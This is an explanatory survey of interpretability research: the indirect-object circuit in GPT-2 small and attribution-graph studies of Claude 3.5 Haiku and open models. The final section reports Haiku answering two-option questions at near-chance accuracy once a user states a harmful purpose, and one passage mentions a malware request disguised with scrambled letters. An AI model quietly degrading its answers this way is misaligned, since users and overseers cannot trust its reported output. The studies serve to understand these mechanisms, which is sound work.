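To test whether a head directly affects a given receiver, the researchers ran the original sentence but replaced that head's output with its output on the counterpart sentence. They froze all other heads at their original outputs and let the MLP blocks recompute. They saved the resulting input to the receiver, then ran the original sentence again with this saved input and let everything after the receiver proceed normally. A large drop in the logit difference meant that the connection mattered.

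With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. The first three are the name movers, which on average put 59% of their attention on the right name.

To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads scored 98% on the same test with the sign of the OV matrix reversed.

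Four heads in layers 7 and 8 strongly affected the name movers' queries, the vectors that help determine which tokens a head attends to. These four, called S-inhibition heads, put about half of their attention on the second "John". Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John".

The S-inhibition heads output information about the first "John" without attending to it, so another head must have written that information at the second "John". Patching the values that the S-inhibition heads read at the second "John" identified the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching the induction heads' keys at "went" then identified the previous-token heads.

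| Class | Heads | What they act on directly |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Logits, raising the right name |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Logits, lowering the right name |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Values or keys of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Values or keys of the S-inhibition heads |
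| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Keys of the induction heads |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Logits, once the name movers are off |

The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid a certain name ("John") or a certain place in the sentence. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names, with the first two names swapped, or with both changes. A simple sum described the results well:

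logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

Here "position" is 1 if the signal points to the original place and −1 if it points to the other name's place. "Name" is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

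The position signal is therefore the stronger of the two, and it comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Giving these heads a false position caused at least 88% of the drop that came from doing the same to the S-inhibition heads, while giving them different names in the same places caused less than 8%. The signal seems to encode the distance between the two "Johns" rather than a fixed place in the text, because lengthening the opening did not change the logit difference.

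### How complete the circuit is

When everything outside the circuit was mean-ablated, its 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues still preferred the larger circuit because it did better on completeness. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports normalised scores from 0.64 to 0.96 for the 26-head circuit, depending on the ablation method.

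When they knocked out random sets of heads or whole classes, the large circuit performed similarly to the full model, while the smaller circuit performed much worse. They then searched for the sets that produced the largest gaps between circuit and model, adding one head at a time. For the large circuit, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. The sets mixed heads from several classes, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

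The circuit did better on minimality. Once a suitable set of other heads had been removed, removing any given head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. But 1% is a low threshold. With the set chosen for head 11.9, removing that head lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41.

The largest omission is the MLP blocks, which stayed switched on throughout. Knocking out any one of them did little damage, except for the first, whose loss made the model prefer the wrong name. Knocking out all the others together also made it prefer the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on the MLP blocks, whose contribution the circuit does not explain. Wang and colleagues also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or check the wiring of the duplicate-token and induction heads in the weights.

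The circuit also reproduces few of the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested it separately on sentences that GPT-2 small gets right and those it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on nearly all of the first group but made the same mistake in only 15.2% of the second. They then searched for omitted heads that would close this gap, counting each head at each position as a separate addition. With 63 additions, the share of reproduced errors on new sentences rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. In one sentence, the restored heads changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers, so that the circuit chose "Courtney" over "Sara", as the full model does. Because the model is wrong in less than 1% of cases, such influences have little effect on an average over all sentences.

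Comparing only two names also hides some of what the model does. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, counted an answer as right only if the first word GPT-2 small generated was the correct name. On their 300 prompts, the model failed 93.3% of the time when the object was "the keys" and 7.5% of the time otherwise. This doesn't contradict the 99.3%, because the test is stricter than ranking one name above another. But it shows that the choice of object affects the model's answer, although the task was designed as if the objects were interchangeable.

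### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. To check that they had not missed any name movers, they knocked out all three known ones at once and found that the logit difference fell by only 5%. A second round of path patching showed that other heads now affected the logits far more strongly. The researchers kept the eight strongest that were not already in another class and called them backup name movers. The negative heads also pushed less against the right name, and head 10.7 began to support it.

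Before the knockout, four of the eight backup heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names about equally, one preferred the first "John", and one attended to the second. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backups might result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spare parts.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured again how the backup heads take over from the name movers, using their own set of sentences. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. With the name movers removed, holding the backups at their usual outputs lowered the logit difference by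 a further 0.57, so the backups' change in behaviour compensates for part of the loss.

A simple ablation study would underestimate the importance of both the name movers and the backups. The name movers would appear to provide only about a tenth of the model's preference for "Mary", because the backups compensate when the name movers are removed. Since the name movers are still running when each backup is tested, the backups would also appear to matter little.

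Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head on any measure that tests each head separately in the intact model. They instead measure each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.941 at recovering the known backups, where chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. The best standard method they tried on the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups. The method can therefore find backups only for heads that the researcher already knows to remove.

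### Why patching scores are hard to read

Backups are one case of a wider problem with patching. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare the scores from the two directions of patching: the loss when a head's corrupted output enters the clean run, and the recovery when its clean output enters the corrupted run. The two are related by

loss = recovery + interaction

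where the interaction is the part of the effect that depends on what the rest of the model is doing.

If two heads are interchangeable and either can raise the logit difference from 0 to 3, corrupting one in the clean run changes nothing, so the loss is 0. Restoring one in the corrupted run recovers the full 3, so the interaction is −3. If both heads are needed, corrupting either one reduces the logit difference to 0, a loss of 3. Restoring one alone recovers nothing, so the interaction is +3.

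Both patterns occur in the IOI circuit. The backup heads have low loss scores because of negative interaction. The duplicate-token and previous-token heads rank very low by recovery because they are useful only when later heads are also processing the right sentence. Across all the heads in GPT-2 small, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.509 when the corrupted sentences contained three new names and 0.919 when they only swapped the two names.

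The effects of ablating whole groups of heads are no easier to predict. In the same study, ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 in the circuit lowered it by more than 4.

### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues did not know whether such compensation happened outside their task. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it in factual recall, where knocking out one attention layer increased the effect of another. It is therefore unclear whether the original answer should be attributed to the layer that had the effect in the intact model or to the parts that replace it. It is also puzzling that a model would use capacity to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use.

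Compensation also happens in ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data, and found it in other model families and sizes. Many heads in later layers were partly repaired. Some of the repair comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream when a head's contribution is removed, and some from MLP neurons that normally counteract the head.

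In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that no special repair mechanism is needed. Instead of deleting name movers 9.6 and 9.9, they shifted their outputs gradually towards the values from a sentence with the two names exchanged, and measured how each later head responded:

contribution of a head = constant + γ · λ

Here λ is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 when the name movers no longer distinguish between the names, and −1 when their signal is fully reversed. A negative γ means the head opposes the name movers' signal even in the unmodified model, and opposes it less as the signal weakens. If a backup head switched on only after the name movers failed, its response would stay flat and then rise.

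Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the formula, all with negative γ. Head 10.7 had the strongest response, with γ = −0.886, larger in magnitude than the other nine combined. Earlier researchers had found that this head lowers the score of whatever token the model currently favours. When the name movers give "Mary" less support, the head has less to suppress. This would also explain why the negative heads weakened in the original knockout.

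In their main test, on four larger models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 components followed the same formula, and 52 of those worked against the signal. The name-picking test covers only ten heads, and in both tests other smooth curves might fit as well as a straight line. Two of the backups barely responded. But the backups that Gong and colleagues call dormant were already contributing 0.57 before the name movers were removed, which fits an existing response better than a backup that stays inactive until needed. Under either explanation, the damage from an ablation depends on both what the head was doing and how the rest of the model behaves without it.

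### When both names occur twice

The three-step algorithm should fail on sentences that repeat both names, because it crosses out both and has no answer left. Wang and colleagues had already shown that such sentences cause more errors, though the model still usually chose the right name. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the circuit itself on such sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). One version inserts "Mary was happy" just before John gives the drink. A harder version adds another sentence that mentions Mary a third time.

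GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in about 89% of the sentences with two Marys. Surprisingly, the circuit did much better than the full model, as this table of logit differences shows. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Sentences | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness of original circuit | Newly found circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
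| Only "John" repeated | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 | (same as original) |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 | 1.621 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 | 0.974 |

The circuit owes this success to the way researchers isolate it:

1. In the original sentences, only "John" was repeated. The circuit therefore includes paths into the duplicate-token heads from the second "John" but not from any other name.
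2. To run the circuit alone, the researcher mean-ablates every path outside it. In the new sentences, this includes the paths from the second "Mary".
3. The duplicate-token and induction heads now receive information about the repeated "John" but not about the repeated "Mary".
4. This changes what the S-inhibition heads attend to. In the full model, head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it gives "John" more than twice as much as "Mary".
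5. The name movers accordingly avoid "John" and copy "Mary".

The choice of paths therefore builds the answer into the circuit. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", after S2, the usual label for the second mention of the subject. It can't show up in the original sentences, where "John" is the only name to suppress, so a high faithfulness score on those sentences doesn't rule it out.

They then repeated the path patching on the new sentences. All 26 heads from the old circuit reappeared, and no new ones were needed. The only additions to the original 110 paths were 10 from the second mention of "Mary" and another 10 from the third. With these paths added, the circuits behaved more like the model, reaching 77% and 79% of its logit difference. This is good evidence that the model uses the same heads, although the circuits leave more than a fifth of its preference for the right name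 unexplained.

If both names are marked as repeats, something else must favour "Mary". One factor is that S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 mostly attend to the second "John", even in the full model. Name order also matters, as the model's logit difference was about 2.8 when "Mary" came first in the sentence and 1.2 when "John" did. Nainani and colleagues traced part of this effect to previous-token head 2.2, which responds more strongly to whichever name comes first. The result thus depends on several competing cues, and crossing out repeated names describes it only when one name is repeated.

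### One circuit for each prompt

All these circuits are averages over many sentences. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) instead trace a separate circuit for each prompt. They record which heads each connection joins and also what passes along it.

Franco and colleagues start from a head that affects the answer and the token it attends to. A head's QK matrix breaks down into pairs of directions, one for the position that attends and one for the position it attends to. An earlier component can influence the head's attention by writing along one of these directions, a contribution they call a signal. They remove the most influential signals one after another until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit, and the search moves on to the components that wrote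 them. The method needs no corrupted prompt.

They then compared the circuits by how many signals each shared with the others. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right answer came first, as in "Mary and John", or second, as in "John and Mary". The wording of the templates made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits fell into more and smaller groups, which did follow the wording.

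Many signals in GPT-2 small were the same whichever name came first, but those received by name mover 9.9 differed greatly between the two orders. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues label "second item in a parallel pair". S-inhibition head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", and 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this signal doesn't help, and 9.9 relies on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

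This may be part of what Wang and colleagues measured as the position signal. They averaged over both name orders, so their circuit could show that position matters but not that the model handles the two orders differently.

A language model wrote the labels for these signals. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the labels passed a test of whether they fit the signal's strongest examples better than random ones, so they are suggestive at best. The method also identifies causes of attention rather than of the answer, and it does not trace what leads an MLP block to send a signal, so it leaves much the same gap as the original circuit.

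Franco and colleagues found a similar division between heads and signals across languages. They gave mGPT, a multilingual model, versions of the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits shared many components across all four languages. Their signals grouped first by name order and then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

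### What "the" IOI circuit can mean

There is strong evidence that GPT-2 small uses a single circuit to pick the right name, if a circuit is defined as a list of attention heads. The same 26 heads appear whether the first or the second name is repeated, and head 9.9 moves the right name in both cases. But the list includes only the heads that matter most on average. It omits others that produce particular errors, and it does not explain what the MLP blocks do.

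However, a list of heads does not determine the algorithm, because the connections that matter depend on which names are repeated, and the signals on those connections depend on name order. Predicting the model's answer to a new sentence also requires this information, and predictions from the original diagram would have been wrong for sentences with two Marys. The IOI circuit is best understood as a set of shared parts that GPT-2 small uses in several related ways. The 2022 diagram shows the average of those ways over sentences in which exactly one name occurs twice.

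## Tracing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in open models

The name-picking circuit leaves the MLP blocks unexplained. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, designed its attribution graphs to follow a computation through those blocks, one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The second paper reports intermediate steps in some of Haiku's answers, including what looked like planning a rhyme in advance. For most prompts, though, the method did not produce a satisfying explanation, and it could not show why attention heads attend to particular tokens.

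### Replacing the MLP blocks

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Write x(k) for the residual stream at layer k. The feature activations at that layer are

a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

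The matrix E(k) scores the stream against each feature, and JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero. The imitated MLP output at layer m then adds up what all the features so far write to it:

imitated output(m) = sum over k ≤ m of D(k→m) a(k)

Training adjusts E and D to bring the imitated outputs close to the real ones, and penalises active features. Haiku's largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active at each token.

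Cross-layer transcoders shorten circuits because their features can write to several layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into features in the first layer. The shorter circuit is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the concept in stages, the shorter circuit doesn't show this.

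Replacing every MLP block with the imitation gives a replacement model, whose errors build up from layer to layer. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

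To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a *local* replacement model in two further steps:

1. At every layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real and the imitated MLP output.
2. They freeze the attention patterns and the scales of layer normalisation at the values from the original run.

The local model now matches the original's activations and output exactly, but it does so by construction, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. The error terms also have no interpretation. They influence later features, but nothing in the local model explains where they come from.

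### From connections to a readable graph

Freezing attention and normalisation makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The strength of the connection from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s → t) = activation of s · weight(s → t)

The weight is the sum of all the direct paths from s's output to t's input, whether they run straight through the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge between them has a strength of 4 × 0.5 = 2. Adding the strengths of all the edges into "say Austin", some of which are negative, gives that feature's value before the threshold.

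These edges form the attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a pruning algorithm ranks nodes and edges by their total influence on the output, both direct and indirect. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour, often leaving hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

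Researchers then label the features by hand, using the texts that activate them most and the tokens they promote. They group features that play the same role on the prompt into "supernodes". This grouping is necessary because many features are narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

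Features that look alike can also do different things. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that both seemed to stand for green. Both were active when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it. The second feature fed into features for the numerical colour codes that programmers use. When researchers asked about the code for green, suppressing this feature made the model give the code for blue.

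The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick the effective feature from each of ten sets of such lookalikes. They scored its rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.446 when given the usual descriptions and 0.355 when given a list of the later features that each candidate feeds into. A label based on the usual descriptions is therefore weak evidence of what a feature does on a given prompt.

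### Testing the graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original model, usually by multiplying their activations by a negative number, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to adjust the interpretation to match the results.

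Some of the agreement is automatic, however, because the technique prevents a change from having indirect effects before a chosen layer. Features up to that layer must therefore respond as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues also tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

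Broader tests gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted fairly well how much ablating the first would change the second (a rank correlation of 0.72). One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original model responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew substantially over more layers, so a single link in a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

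Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from those prompts. Error terms cause some of the failures. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what made Haiku refuse.

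The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer are active by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. A researcher reading the graph would miss this suppression unless they already knew to look for it. The work is also slow. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words.

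### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The attribution graph contains both a route through Texas and a direct route. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which promote "say Austin" features. The word "capital" activates features that promote capitals in general, and these also feed into "say Austin". "Dallas" features also have direct positive connections to "Austin" features.

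Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by suppressing one group at a time:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Haiku then named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
- Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

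They then replaced the intermediate step. They identified a group of "California" features using the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the strongest evidence for two-step reasoning, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with other places, though places that are not US states needed stronger activation. The experiments do not show how much the direct route from Dallas contributes to the normal answer.

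Similar structure has turned up in open models. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that groups and labels features automatically, and tests it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a question about the same capital. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability, much as Haiku stopped naming capitals. Steering a group labelled "Dallas Texas" left "Austin" at 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Many other groups with labels about other states hardly affected the answer.

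Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, software for building such graphs in open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) report in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the two-step circuits found with it in Gemma-2 2B look similar to Haiku's.

### A task with a known circuit

Researchers had no earlier analysis of Haiku's circuits to compare with these results, so the interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on GPT-2 small, using a task that Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had analysed in 2023. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number greater than 11. Their study had found MLP neurons that together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

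For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. It built an attribution graph for the prompt above and picked out the features most strongly connected to the ten most likely answers. It then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered the model's score for each possible end year.

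Many of the most influential features favoured larger numbers, and in ordinary text they were active just before large numbers in a sequence. To that extent, the method recovered the known mechanism without the specially designed experiments of the original study. But the individual features matched that mechanism less closely than the neurons had. The feature with the strongest connection to "18" promoted end years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

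Other features followed patterns that had no clear counterpart in the earlier study. One promoted even numbers after odd ones and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Another promoted multiples of five.

Part of the difference may come from selecting features on a single prompt, since a graph for 1711 picks up features specific to 11. Goodfire suggests that averaging over many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The analysis also measures each feature's direct contribution separately, so it cannot show how the features combine or which of them are necessary in GPT-2 small. The replication therefore supports the claim that the method can find relevant parts, but not yet that it can recover the right algorithm from them.

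### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, writing the second line word by word and choosing a rhyming word only at the end.

The graph for "rabbit" traced the word back to features at the line break between the two lines. The word "it" at the end of the first line activated features for its sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then made Haiku more likely to end the second line with "rabbit".

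The researchers ran several interventions on these features:

- When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break and let Haiku write the line again, the new line ended in "habit".
- When they activated a "green" feature there instead, Haiku wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed.
- They also suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and activated "green" at each token in turn. Only the intervention at the line break changed the prediction for the last word.
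- Suppressing "rabbit" changed words earlier in the line too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help to produce "like". Without them, Haiku chose a transition that suited "habit".

Suppression is the stronger test because it removes a feature that Haiku had activated by itself. Activating "green" shows that Haiku can write towards a word researchers insert, but it might not normally do so. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

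### Planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five models from the open Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Ameisen also led the work on the original method, so this is not a fully independent check. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to produce a context that suits the word (backward planning). Decoding a future word from the activations is not enough, since a model that always outputs the same word would pass that test.

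The simplest task requires looking one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should output "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always output "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14-billion-parameter model got over 80% of them right.

Attribution graphs showed features for "accountant" that were active before the article "an". Hanna and Ameisen set such features to zero on examples the models had got right, and "an" became less likely. On examples the models had got wrong, they multiplied the features' activations by five, and "an" became much more likely. Doing the same to random features did not help. The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these models seem to have a rudimentary form of the same mechanism. In cases that called for "a", the interventions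 had almost no effect, probably because "a" is the default.

The planning feature for "accountant" raises the score of "an" largely through intermediate features that promote the article, and less through a direct link between two words that often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen blocked all effects through other features, the interventions became much weaker. Similar features also appeared when the models had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number. In that case it is less plausible that the models treat the two words as one long word, as they might with "an accountant".

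Couplets gave a different result. Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 first lines and had each model write the second. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, using the following circuit:

1. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan.
2. Near the end of that line, features for approaching the end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where features represent the rhyming sound.
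4. The sound features become active in the second line as well and promote a word that rhymes.

To test for forward planning, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the sound features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then often switched to the new rhyme, with an accuracy of about 40% at best. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from each line and asked the model to supply it while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model did about equally well whether the rest of the line came from the steered or the original version, so the wording changes caused by steering had not made the new rhyme easier to reach.

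These models seldom planned far ahead, but they showed some signs of shorter plans. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a "say night" feature active before it wrote "in the night". When the researchers used features like this to steer how the models continued simple stories, the larger models sometimes produced a whole phrase that led up to the target word.

### Looking for a plan at the line break

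Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation*, searched four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters for the planning position found in Haiku. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for the study's transcoders and therefore chose features by the words they directly promote. This method could miss a feature that represents a planned word in some other way.

In the main experiment, the prompt was a poem that stopped just before its last rhyming word. Steering towards a different rhyme had an effect at only one position, almost always the final token of the prompt. Steering at the line break had no effect. In two of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the new word became likely enough to change the text, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

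Stopping the poem there leaves no line to plan, so Jacopin also let the models write the last line in full. In one set of tests, activating a word's features at the line break made that word the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and left the rhyme unchanged. In a final experiment that did not rely on features, Jacopin replaced the whole residual stream at the line break, in every layer, with that from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

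These small models evidently do not store a rhyme at the line break in a form that controls the next line. This fits the circuit in Qwen-3, where the model can attend directly to the rhyming word when needed. Jacopin treats the result as limiting how far the Haiku finding generalises, not as refuting it, because Haiku is far larger and was studied with a much more detailed transcoder.

### What frozen attention hides

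When a prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and its next sentence breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". In the attribution graph, an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output accounts for this. But the graph is built with the attention pattern held fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than another word. For an induction head, how the model selects that word is the whole mechanism, and researchers had already worked it out in small models by studying the QK matrix.

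Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features. A head's score for attending from position i to position j then breaks down into pairs of features, one at each position:

score(i, j) = sum over f and g of a(f) a(g) · v(f)ᵀ (QᵀK) v(g) + other terms

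Here f is a feature at position i, the query side, and g is a feature at position j, the key side. Each has an activation a and a direction v. The other terms come from constants and from what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. A large positive term means the pair of features draws the head's attention to j, and a negative term means the pair pushes attention away from j. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, to know which heads to explain.

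At the second "Aunt", the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from these heads' calculations, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Its induction mechanism thus matches by meaning as well as by the identity of the preceding word. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When the researchers froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

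Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Using the same method, Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and another set does so when it does not. They had instead expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one. Exchanging "yellow" for "red" on the query side of these heads was enough to flip the answer from "Yes" to "No".

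This approach explains only one position's score at a time, although attention depends on how that score compares with all the others. Effects through the MLP blocks are also no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt in question. Frozen attention remains common in open software. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight graphics processors, but they list attention as future work.

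### How a harmful intent changes the answer

Answering a multiple-choice question depends heavily on attention, because the model has to find the right option and copy its letter. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Haiku that do this by matching query-side features for needing to answer a multiple-choice question with a key-side "correct answer" feature at the right option.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a preliminary study of what happens to these heads when the user states a harmful purpose. The researchers wrote 129 two-option questions, and Haiku answered all of them correctly. When a statement of harmful intent came before the question, Haiku's accuracy fell to 48.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

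The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so Haiku could usually still distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. But the heads now gave the two options similar amounts of attention, and often slightly more to the wrong one, which ruled out the possibility that they still selected the right option and a later layer reversed the choice. The problem therefore had to arise in the attention scores.

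Breaking these scores down into pairs of features showed that the usual pair still drew attention to the right option, but a query-side feature labelled "refuse and redirect" lowered the score by interacting with key-side "harm detection" features. In ordinary conversations, "refuse and redirect" is active when Claude detects a harmful request and offers an alternative. Its interaction with harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features, while its interaction with "correct answer" was negligible.

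Steering against this one feature restored accuracy to 93%. Applying the change only to the query side of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention.

The other half of the mechanism is less clear. If harm detection pushes attention away from the right option, weakening it on that option should also restore the answer, but this did not work consistently. Strengthening it on the *wrong* option raised accuracy to 81%. Anthropic suggests the model may assess harm across many layers, so weakening one feature is not enough. Parts of the residual stream that the features do not capture also interact with "refuse and redirect".

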